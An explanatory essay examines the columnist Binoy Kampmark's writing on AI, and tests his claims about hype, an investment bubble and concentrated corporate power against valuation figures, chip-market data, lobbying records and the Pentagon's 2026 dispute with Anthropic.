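# Binoy Kampmark on AI hype, the investment bubble and corporate power

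## Who is Binoy Kampmark, and what has he written about the AI boom?

Binoy Kampmark is a historian and political columnist who has taught at RMIT University in Melbourne. He usually writes about war, diplomacy and international law, and in 2026 he was writing a column roughly every two days. Since September 2025 he has published at least eight columns on artificial intelligence. Most attack the companies that build it, chiefly OpenAI (maker of the chatbot ChatGPT) and its rival Anthropic, or the governments and armed forces keen to use it.

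The AI boom began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investors then put large sums into the companies that build AI models and into their suppliers, above all Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips. Critics complain of AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do or will earn that go beyond the evidence. Many also say the investment has created a bubble.

A company's valuation is what investors judge it to be worth, based on its share price or the price they paid in its latest private funding round. Whittle and Mills (2025), in *What could burst the AI bubble?*, put OpenAI's valuation at US$500 billion in October 2025, up from US$157 billion a year earlier. An investment bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what future earnings can plausibly justify. A valuation that triples in a year is therefore grounds for suspicion but not proof of a bubble, since the company's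 earnings prospects may also have improved. Gary Smith, an economist interviewed in Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, thinks AI share prices are already higher than earnings prospects justify.

### Training and outlets

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Dr Kampmark was a Commonwealth Scholar at Selwyn College, Cambridge, and was lecturing at RMIT in April 2022. *Binoy Kampmark*, an author profile on the Ghanaian news site Modern Ghana, describes his research as lying where law, international relations and history meet. It lists topics including conflict, diplomacy, refugees, terrorism, "rogue" states and undocumented citizens, but not economics or computing. He has won awards from an association for the study of forced migration and from *Limina*, a history journal at the University of Western Australia, and he has written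 background material on the American Civil War and the Second World War for the History Channel in Britain. He offers himself to broadcasters as an expert on security, terrorism and politics.

That background suits him to some of what he writes about AI. A scholar of war and law can read a defence department's plans for autonomous weapons, or a lawsuit against a chatbot company, and notice what is missing. But judging whether OpenAI is worth US$500 billion requires analysing its revenue, its spending on chips and data centres, how fast those chips lose value, and the terms on which investors put their money in. Judging whether a model can do what its maker claims requires test results and an understanding of how models learn from data. Kampmark's profile gives no sign of practice in either field, and because he files every second day, he has little time to acquire it. He may still be right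 about a bubble, as outsiders sometimes are, but on that subject his background gives readers no reason to believe him beyond the evidence he presents.

According to Modern Ghana, his columns appear in The Conversation, which publishes academics for general readers, the Australian magazine Eureka Street, the left-wing American site CounterPunch and the New Zealand news site Scoop. He also has author pages at Middle East Monitor (*Dr Binoy Kampmark*, 2023) and the Australian socialist paper Green Left (*Binoy Kampmark*), where he has reported on Australia's deal to supply the United States with critical minerals. Several of these outlets exist to oppose Western foreign policy or corporate power, and most of their readers will already share his suspicions.

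Kampmark wrote about technology companies well before ChatGPT. In June 2017 he discussed the European Commission's competition case against Google and took up the complaint that the company had deprived European consumers of "genuine choice and innovation". His essays on Index on Censorship's *Binoy Kampmark* page cover surveillance, governments that stifle the internet, and who decides what a search engine shows. He also wrote about the huge 2022 data breach at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company. He therefore came to AI with settled views about monopoly, surveillance and corporate carelessness.

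### The AI columns

All eight columns ran on Scoop. The journal On Line Opinion republished the 17 September 2026 column five days later, but it is counted only once here.

| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2025 | Superfluous Appointments: Albania's Sunny AI Minister | Albania's appointment of an AI "minister" |
| 6 August 2026 | Project Panama: Scanning And Book Destruction At Anthropic | Books as training material |
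| 31 August 2026 | Autonomous Weapons And Killer Robots: New Warnings, Old Habits | Weapons that select their own targets |
| 17 September 2026 | Counterfeit Righteousness: Anthropic, AI And The Pacing Fallacy | AI companies' calls to slow down |
| 6 October 2026 | Perilous Surrender: The Pentagon Falls For Artificial Intelligence | The US military's plans for AI |
| 10 October 2026 | Waffling At The UN: OpenAI, Anthropic And Selling Artificial Intelligence | AI companies and the United Nations |
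| 19 October 2026 | The Language Of Extermination: NAZA, Artificial Intelligence And Gaza | AI and the war in Gaza |
| 22 October 2026 | Defective Products: OpenAI, Dangerous Chatbots And Deception | Lawsuits against OpenAI |

Scoop's running list of Kampmark's work, *Binoy Kampmark*, has sixty columns between 5 July and 27 October 2026. Seven are about AI, and four of those appeared within seventeen days in October. In the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, he was writing instead about the death of Queen Elizabeth II, submarines and Australian universities. The list has no AI columns for January and February 2024, more than a year into the boom, though it does include one on a US Senate hearing with the heads of social media companies. None of his twenty columns from April and May 2025 is about AI either. Other months may include more AI columns, so eight is a minimum.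 But Kampmark is prolific and passed over AI in two separate stretches of the boom, so he probably did not treat it as a main subject until 2026.

Scoop prints a sentence or two from each column under its title, and these excerpts give the gist of Kampmark's claims. His most frequent claim is that people in authority are handing their judgment to machines. In the first column, he criticises Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister, for deciding to appoint what Kampmark calls the world's first AI minister. He objects that Rama was avoiding solutions that draw on "people, insight and experience" because a machine is less trouble. Nearly a year later, he makes the same complaint about autonomous weapons, describing an "unshakeable" military faith in "murderous machines", under which human control over decisions diminishes until the person in charge merely consumes data. The Pentagon column of 6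 October makes the complaint in its title, which uses the word "surrender".

This worry is reasonable whether AI works well or badly. An officer who approves whatever targets a system proposes has given up control even if the system is usually right. The worry therefore fits awkwardly with the charge of hype. In the Albanian column, Kampmark presents AI as a gimmick and a poor substitute for competent officials. By the autumn of 2026 he is writing about a technology that can kill people. The two positions are compatible, since a poor substitute for judgment is most dangerous when it controls a weapon, but his emphasis has moved from the silliness of AI to the harm it does.

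His other recurring claim is that AI companies pose as responsible while selling something harmful. Kampmark (2026) makes this claim most fully in *Counterfeit righteousness*. Its title and timing suggest that it responds to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on the weekend of 12 and 13 September. Karpf (2026) recounts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei argued for slowing the development of AI and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Kampmark saw a "gambit" in which the companies "have it all ways" by forecasting terror from models of their own design, offering to regulate it or slow it down, and unleashing it anyway when the need arises. He takes the danger seriously here, and objects that the people warning of it are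 also causing it, not that they invented it to impress investors.

The column on the United Nations belongs with this one, since its title describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "selling" AI. In it, Kampmark also scorns the officials for being "in a muddle" over AI. He calls the technology "both a poisoned chalice and rich cornucopia of opportunity", and the second half of that phrase is a rare concession that AI might do some good. His column on the lawsuits against OpenAI appeared twelve days later. He finds a common theme of deception in the suits, which allege that the company presented itself as "a responsible actor" and ChatGPT as a safe tool for the young.

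Kampmark has one column on Project Panama, the scanning and destruction of books at Anthropic, and one on Gaza. In the first, he quotes a spokesman for the German publishers' and booksellers' association, who complains that AI companies train their models on copyrighted works without consent or payment. The second mentions artificial intelligence in its title, but the passage on Scoop is about the refusal to discuss what happened in Gaza. Kampmark cites the historian Omer Bartov, who credits NAZA with confronting a "state of denial".

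None of the eight is mainly about Nvidia, share prices or the finances of the AI companies. The financial case is the part of Kampmark's argument furthest from his training and, in these months at least, the part he wrote about least, which matters to readers who know him as a critic of the AI bubble. Corporate power is closer to his usual subjects, and his 2026 columns on it continue what he wrote about Google in 2017.

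Kampmark's view of AI companies seems to have changed little, perhaps because he had already made the same argument about other industries. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, he wrote about Gautam Adani, the Indian billionaire, whom he called an "ecological crossdresser". He asked readers to imagine a tobacco producer who invests in limiting smoke, or an arms manufacturer at a conference on banning weapons. His September 2026 column makes very nearly the same argument about AI companies and AI safety. His targets did change. In 2025 he was mocking a prime minister for buying into AI, and by the following autumn he was mostly criticizing the companies selling it and the generals.

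### How he argues

Kampmark works from documents and other people's reporting. His 2026 columns cite an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, a law firm's review of the financier Leon Black, and an Israeli newspaper's account of warnings given to Benjamin Netanyahu. His AI columns similarly cite lawsuits, the booksellers' spokesman and Bartov. This makes him a useful guide to public records, and readers can usually trace a quotation to its original speaker. The passages on Scoop do not cite company accounts or technical papers on AI.

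Kampmark often draws on history. His column on horsemeat goes back to what Charles Dickens published on the subject in his weekly, *Household Words*, and one on Jeffrey Archer goes back to a 1969 by-election. He uses history less when writing about AI. He does point out, though, that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already running simulated air combat between AI agents and experienced pilots before the Pentagon announced its new enthusiasm for AI, so the "surrender" of October 2026 had been developing for some time. In these passages, he doesn't compare the AI boom to the obvious precedents, the railway manias of the nineteenth century and the dot-com crash of 2000.

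Kampmark's tone is polemical, and he tends to state his verdict first. The titles of five of his AI columns begin with "Superfluous", "Counterfeit", "Perilous", "Waffling" and "Defective". "Defective" is less abusive than it looks, because it is a standard term in American product-liability law. He also likes words from religion and drink, writing that the military has "faith" in its machines and that the Pentagon's pursuit of AI is "intoxicating". Such language implies that anyone impressed by AI has stopped thinking, so he doesn't have to ask whether they had reasons.

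Kampmark's reliability depends a good deal on the subject. He writes about the OpenAI lawsuits like someone who knows the law, saying that the company "allegedly" advertised its product as safe and attributing the theme of deception to the suits. He drops this caution when he writes about Anthropic. It is well documented that the companies both build dangerous models and warn about them, but he presents his claim about their motive, that the warnings are a "gambit", as if it were equally well established.

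Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, published a reply to Amodei on the same day. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks of AI worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in that race, has managed two profitable quarters in a row, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of US$30 trillion. His objection would hold even if Amodei were sincere. Kampmark criticizes much the same conflict of interest but makes it a question of Amodei's sincerity, which nobody outside Anthropic can settle.

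## Why does he call the AI boom a bubble, and was he right?

Kampmark (2026) makes his financial charge in *Waffling at the UN*, his October column about the United Nations. He complains of AI executives "spruiking their overvalued, loss-making firms" ("spruiking" is Australian for hawking), sowing "discord and fear" and then courting governments. The word "overvalued" implies a bubble, but he gives no figures in that sentence for OpenAI, Nvidia or any other company, so readers who want to test the claim have to find the numbers themselves.

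Kampmark argues that the companies lose money, yet investors pay prices that only large profits could justify, and that governments that partner with them will share the embarrassment "should things sour". The last point is shrewd, because a minister who has signed up with an AI company has a reason to keep it from failing.

The first step in Kampmark's argument, that the two companies in his title are "loss-making", is half right. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that OpenAI lost US$7.8 billion in the first half of 2025. But the description was out of date for Anthropic, which had already had the two profitable quarters that Karpf mentioned.

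A company that loses money isn't necessarily overvalued, either. Someone who buys a newly planted orchard knows it will lose money for some years, and pays for the later harvests. The price is too high only if those harvests will never repay it. To show that OpenAI is overvalued, Kampmark would need an estimate of what it could earn in the 2030s.

### Two claims that come apart

Hype and a bubble are separate charges, though critics of the boom tend to combine them. Even if AI did everything its sellers say, its companies could still cost more than they will ever earn.

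Cisco Systems is the standard example. It made much of the hardware behind the internet, and it was a real company with a useful product, as a column in CounterPunch points out. Its share price rose by more than 2,000% between the start of 1996 and its peak in 2000, then crashed. The internet became as important as enthusiasts had hoped, but people who bought Cisco at the peak still lost most of their money. A product can also fall well short of its advertising and make its owners rich, as happens with diet pills.

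People who think AI companies are overvalued can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, argues in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* that rogue technology is not going to kill anyone, and that the threat to worry about is to global financial stability. Kampmark takes the dangers of AI much more seriously, but he also thinks the companies are overvalued.

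### Does AI do less than its sellers say?

Sceptics had good evidence when Kampmark mocked Albania's AI minister in September 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects, far short of the talk of automated workers.

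Thirteen months later, the best score had risen more than sixteenfold. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This test no longer supports calling AI a gimmick, but the best model still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. A client who uses it needs someone who can tell the good results from the bad, and that person's time is part of the cost.

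METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, largely in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A business would need a model to succeed more than half the time, but the trend is steep, and a model that fails on half of 27-hour tasks may be reliable on two-hour tasks.

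The technology industry promised that AI would revolutionise work and boost productivity, according to the Sydney Sun's *Despite the AI hype, some experts warn of a bubble* (2026). But in a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research study, cited in the encyclopedia article *AI bubble*, 90% of firms reported no impact of AI on the workplace or on productivity. Executives still expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. Economists saw something similar in the 1980s, when computers spread through offices for years before measured productivity rose.

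These findings are compatible. The survey came out nine months before the 41.3% score, and it covered changes within firms, which usually lag behind what a model can do in a test. A company has to buy the software, reorganize its work around it and learn which jobs it can do reliably. So the strong version of the hype charge, that AI cannot do valuable work, was defensible in 2025 but is wrong now. A weaker version, that the gains executives promised to the whole economy had not shown up in most firms by early 2026, still holds.

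### What would OpenAI have to earn?

OpenAI was valued at US$500 billion in October 2025 and had revenue of about US$13 billion, according to *AI bubble*. Investors were therefore paying about 38 times revenue.

Whether 38 is too many depends on how fast revenue grows and how much of it becomes profit. If investors want a return of 10% a year for five years, OpenAI would have to be worth about US$805 billion in 2030. If it is a settled company by then and the market values it at 25 times its annual profit, it would need an annual profit of about US$32 billion. The revenue needed to earn that profit depends on the margin, the share of sales that the company keeps as profit.

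| Profit margin in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $81 billion | 44% |
| 25% | $129 billion | 58% |
| 10% | $322 billion | 90% |

The assumptions are only illustrative, but they show where the disagreement lies. At a 40% margin, the October 2025 price was a bold bet on a fast-growing company, but at 10% it looks hopeless, since very few companies have nearly doubled their sales every year for five years from a base of $13 billion. The table's assumption that OpenAI issues no new shares is also generous. In practice, the company keeps selling shares to pay its bills, so each existing investor owns a shrinking part of whatever it eventually earns.

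The margin in turn depends on why OpenAI loses money. RTÉ suggests that it may need ten times its revenue to make a profit. That would be achievable if the losses came mainly from building new models, which costs the same however many people pay to use them. But RTÉ's *Bubble Trouble*, from November 2025, describes OpenAI as losing money every time someone uses its technology. If so, more customers will mean bigger losses until OpenAI raises its prices or cuts the cost of each answer.

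OpenAI committed itself to spending US$1.4 trillion on new data centres over eight years, an average of US$175 billion a year. That yearly figure is more than thirteen times its annual revenue at the time.

OpenAI attracted US$110 billion of investment in a record funding round in the first half of 2026. That is more than eight years of revenue at the 2025 rate, but it would cover only seven and a half months of the data-centre plan at its average annual spending. OpenAI's valuation and revenue have both changed since the multiple of 38 was calculated, so that figure describes only one point in time. If revenue doubles while the valuation stays the same, the multiple falls to 19. If both double, it stays at 38, but investors have twice as much to lose.

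Kampmark's term "loss-making" would not fit Nvidia, which makes large profits. By November 2025 its value had risen 300% in two years, according to Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025). But its customers may not be able to keep buying so many chips, and its largest deals raise that doubt because Nvidia itself supplies some of the money.

### How circular financing works

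In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest US$100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals circular financing, because the supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys its products. Suppose, in a smaller hypothetical deal, that Nvidia invests US$10 billion and that the chips cost it US$3 billion to make.

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
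2. OpenAI spends the $10 billion on Nvidia chips.
3. Nvidia delivers the chips, records $10 billion of sales and, after its costs, reports a profit of $7 billion.
4. Investors see Nvidia's sales growing and bid up its shares. They also notice the price that Nvidia paid for its stake, and treat it as evidence of what OpenAI is worth.

At the end, Nvidia has its $10 billion back. It has spent $3 billion making chips, which OpenAI now has, and it holds OpenAI shares in return. Both companies look more valuable, but nobody else has paid for anything.

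None of this is improper in itself. Car makers lend people the money to buy their cars, which works well as long as the borrowers have wages. OpenAI's equivalent of wages is the money its users pay. If that money grows quickly enough, Nvidia will have sold a lot of chips and made a good investment. If it doesn't, Nvidia's stake in OpenAI will lose value just as OpenAI stops ordering chips, whereas an ordinary supplier would lose only the orders.

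Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, discuss the Nvidia investment alongside another 2025 deal, in which a customer was acquiring part of its supplier. OpenAI was taking a 10% stake in AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, so it would gain if news of its own orders pushed up AMD's shares.

In *Is AI a Boom or a Bubble?*, Carvão (2025) warns that circular financing can distort timing and expectations. A chip manufacturer normally judges demand by its orders. When it has paid for some of those orders itself, they partly reflect its own optimism, and it may build far more than anyone needs. In October 2025, Carvão thought the risk of overcapacity was real because consumers had adopted AI faster than businesses.

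The Institute for New Economic Thinking is harsher. It compares the deals to those of the late 1990s, when suppliers and their clients propped up each other's share prices without creating any real value, and says nobody can see clearly where the money for the new deals will come from. The point about the money is strong. The comparison is weaker than it was, because a model that can do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard is creating some value, though it is unclear how much of that value OpenAI can charge for.

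### The spending of 2026

Most of the money in the boom comes from larger companies than OpenAI. According to Fortune (October 2026), *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Amazon plans about US$220 billion of capital spending (money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) in 2026, Alphabet (which owns Google) up to US$205 billion, Microsoft about US$170 billion and Meta up to US$145 billion. The total is up to US$740 billion. The same four companies spent about US$410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

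They have promised much more. With Oracle, they had committed over US$3 trillion to future spending by late October, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. However, that figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some commitments unrelated to AI. A more telling detail in the same report is that the building has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to pay for what they are building, so they have to draw on savings or borrow.

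To justify this spending, AI must at least earn enough to replace the equipment it runs on. Suppose half of the $740 billion goes on chips and servers that last five years. They would lose about $74 billion of their value each year, so AI would have to bring in that much annually after electricity and wages. This is more than five times OpenAI's entire revenue in 2025, and it covers only one year's purchases. After five years of such spending, AI would have to bring in $370 billion a year.

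AI revenue is harder to measure than AI spending. The big companies sell much of their AI inside cloud computing, advertising and office software, so outsiders can't easily tell how much customers would have paid without it. Anthropic's profitable quarters show that selling AI models can make money, but not that it can do so on the scale of $3 trillion.

The borrowing is also relevant to McNamee's fear for financial stability. If a company uses its own profits to build something that turns out to be useless, its shareholders lose, but if it borrows the money, the loss can also reach banks and pension funds that never meant to bet on AI.

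### Two falls in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost US$589 billion in market value, a one-day loss that Project Syndicate (2025) called a record, and the Nasdaq closed down 3%. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, according to GZERO Media, which implies that the company had been worth about US$3.5 trillion before the fall. Mok explains in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that the cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new models performed on a par with OpenAI's at a small fraction of the price. Investors reasoned that if good models needed far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell far fewer.

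AI had got better and cheaper that week, and Nvidia, the leading AI supplier, lost a sixth of its value because of it. Proof that AI works therefore doesn't justify a supplier's share price, and can even lower it by showing that a rival can offer the same thing for less. The episode also weakens the case for treating a crash as proof of a bubble. GZERO Media noted that the markets were taking DeepSeek at its word about its costs, and Nvidia's shares later recovered.

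The second fall was deeper and slower. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 40% between October and mid-November 2026. Jensen Huang, who had led the company throughout the boom, resigned as chief executive on 12 November and later returned to the post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, thought the bubble had popped, but the journalist Derek Thompson disagreed.

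The fall alone is not enough to decide between them, because whether there was a bubble depends on future earnings, which a falling price does not directly measure. McDonald's lost roughly 70% of its value in the dot-com crash, as the CounterPunch column also mentions, though the internet had not affected its hamburger business. Investors may have overreacted in 2026, or the departure of a chief executive may have frightened them. The price could also have been too high both before and after the fall, since a share that quadruples and then loses 40% still costs 2.4 times what it did at the start. A recovery would not settle the question either, because investors could overvalue the shares again.

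Nvidia's customers would provide better evidence. If the bubble had popped, they should be cancelling data centres, and AI companies should be raising money at lower valuations. In late October, with Nvidia's shares already falling, five of the largest technology companies still had their $3 trillion of commitments. That supports Thompson only weakly, because a company cannot easily get out of a 30-year lease and may keep building after its executives have lost confidence in AI.

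Kampmark's column looks prescient because it appeared in the month when the second fall began, but a chipmaker's share price is only indirect evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies he had called overvalued. The figures for 2025 give good support to his claim about OpenAI, which needed years of very rapid growth and a healthy profit margin to be worth what investors had paid. He didn't make that argument, and he didn't say what price would have been fair.

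## Does the AI boom give a few companies too much power?

A crash would make the owners of AI companies poorer, but it would not necessarily make the companies less powerful. A company's power depends on what other people cannot do without it, and its share price is a poor guide to that. Nvidia, for example, still dominated AI chips in November 2026, after its share price fell.

Critics who complain of concentrated power usually mean that a few companies control chips, computing capacity, AI models or access to politicians. A company can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

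### What Kampmark objects to

In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark calls OpenAI and Anthropic the industry's "two giants". He accuses AI firms of forcing their visions on everyone else and promising a utopia that is "just another word for self-enrichment". He also calls AI development "resolutely elitist" in authoritarian and liberal democratic societies alike. He therefore objects to a small class of people, in any country, getting rich by making decisions for everyone else.

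This is a little surprising, because he often objects to American dominance. Kampmark reported in Green Left that Australia's prime minister had placed the country's critical minerals "at the disposal of United States strategic and war interests". On AI, he comes closest to that theme when he attacks as "fallacious" Amodei's proposal that democracies agree on common safety standards and limits. His remedy, which he gives in one sentence, is for all countries to contribute, "irrespective of their ideological stripe". It would not break up any company or tax its owners. In 2017 he took up a complaint about monopoly against Google, but he now complains about elites instead.

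Kampmark's concerns about how information is used predate ChatGPT and extend beyond technology companies. Pearls and Irritations' *Binoy's recent articles* includes summaries of his 2022 columns. One is about Australian retailers "caught red handed" using facial recognition on customers without their knowledge. Another mocks COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app, which was supposed to be a "great surveillance salvation" and identified two positive cases. None of his eight AI columns is mainly about jobs. The closest is the one on Anthropic's book scanning, which complains that authors were not paid.

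### Chips and data centres

The evidence for concentration is strongest in hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. American competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage market share, and they call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. A 60% share alone would contribute 60 × 60, or 3,600.

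That calculation is rough because the authorities would normally look at sales, not chips already installed. But the 60% probably understates the difficulty for a newcomer. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips in their own data centres and rent out time on them, so a company that wants to own its chips has fewer sellers to choose from.

Circular financing has tied Nvidia and AMD to the same customer, OpenAI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking finds it unclear how these deals will affect competition among chipmakers or among companies that sell AI services. They could increase competition or reduce it. OpenAI has a stake in AMD, so it has a reason to help Nvidia's rival grow. But Nvidia also has a stake in OpenAI, which is one of AMD's biggest customers.

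Ownership of the largest computers has also shifted from governments and universities towards companies. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that companies held 80% of the computing power in their sample, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. These shares are approximate because the sample covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity, but a more recent comparison also suggests a wide American lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

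According to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by amassing so much data, computing infrastructure and money that they could outcompete their rivals or buy them. The institute, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, expects the same advantages to decide who wins in AI. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker wrote in December 2023 that "there is no AI without Big Tech", in an article quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*. They argued that nearly every start-up trained its models on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and needed the same companies to reach customers.

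Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, and it shows that newcomers can reach the top. It was a start-up when they wrote, and on 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public in what In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* describes as the largest such offering. But Anthropic relied on computers rented from Amazon and Google, which had also invested in it, and few other start-ups could have raised enough money to follow, so which companies lead the industry changes more easily than how many do.

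### Money and access in Washington

Eight of the largest technology companies spent a record US$71 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit Issue One reported by Raw Story (2026). Although that is a large sum in politics, it is trivial for the technology industry. The banks that handled Anthropic's share sale earned US$550 million in fees, nearly eight times as much.

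Individual owners also have influence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spent US$5.5 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then helped Elon Musk recruit staff for his government cost-cutting department, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to Fortune, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him on how to run its social networks. These cases fit Kampmark's charge of elitism better than anything he says about OpenAI.

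Companies also want things from the government that they cannot easily buy. The AI Now Institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* describes exclusive deals for federal contracts and land, and names OpenAI, Oracle and Meta among the companies seeking long-term partnerships with the Trump administration to build data centres. The usual justification is competition with China, but the institute asks what the public gets in return.

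Safety commitments might be one answer. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

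The White House announced the dates, but the terms leave much to the companies. They hire the auditors, and a company that misses a deadline it voluntarily agreed to does not break the law. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because an auditor hired in December may have to wait a month to learn the minimum standard the company must meet. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large part of the computing capacity, are not among the six companies.

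Still, an evaluator can harshly criticize a company that gives it access. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that Anthropic had not shown that its models lacked harmful aims. METR could publish this because Anthropic had no veto over its conclusions. Whether the accord restrains anyone will depend on whether the new auditors can also publish their conclusions without a company veto.

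### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kampmark describes AI executives courting governments. In 2026 the American government spent much of the year punishing one of them.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Metz (2026) notes in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that Anthropic was then the only company that had supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems, a position that should have protected it if being hard to replace protects a supplier.

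In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It relied on two laws that Congress had written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and it had never before used the label against an American company, according to Quartz (2026). Hegseth went further on social media and suggested that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Trump appeared to extend the ban to every federal agency. The legal basis for these orders was unclear, as the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) warned at the time. Taken literally, Hegseth's version meant that Anthropic could have lost the computers it runs on as well as a customer, because Amazon and Google, which supply those computers, are defence contractors too.

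The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

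The case is good evidence against the idea that AI companies control the American government. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump signed the accord, and Anthropic later accepted its deadlines along with the other five companies. The accord is called voluntary, but it is less so when the government has shown that it can blacklist a company.

But a government does not spread power more widely by coercing a company. The judges' concern also gives Kampmark some support, because an AI company may go on shaping its model's behaviour after the sale, whereas a rifle maker has no say in how a soldier uses a rifle. Even the Pentagon found that troubling in this case. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, rightly blames weak governance. A company and a defence secretary were negotiating a contract to settle how far the state may use AI for surveillance,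 which is a question for legislators.

The dispute is also awkward for Kampmark. He has written two columns attacking military enthusiasm for AI and a third accusing Anthropic of "counterfeit righteousness", yet Anthropic risked its government business to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. The company may also have had commercial reasons, such as its reputation with customers and staff, but the refusal was costly, which would be unusual for a mere pose.

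### Free models and scarce chips

Customers who dislike OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms have plenty of alternatives. Many are open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns from data) anyone can download and run. The best come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo therefore costs roughly an eighth as much per task passed.

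Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged about one-thirtieth of what it cost to run OpenAI's comparable model, according to Green Left's *DeepSeek exposes the soft underbelly of Trump’s tech broligarchy* (2025). DeepSeek also published smaller versions for researchers with little computing power. A company cannot withdraw an open-weight model from someone who has already downloaded it. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants would love to stop competing with one another and gain protection from China. If he is right, they do not yet have the comfortable monopoly their critics describe.

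Running a large model takes much more hardware than downloading it, though. If each parameter takes up one byte, a trillion-parameter model fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory, about thirty times what a good laptop has. Answering even a single question would take at least five AI chips with 200 gigabytes each. Serving a million customers takes many more chips, and training a better model from scratch takes more still. Most people who want to use a large open-weight model will therefore rent computers from a cloud company.

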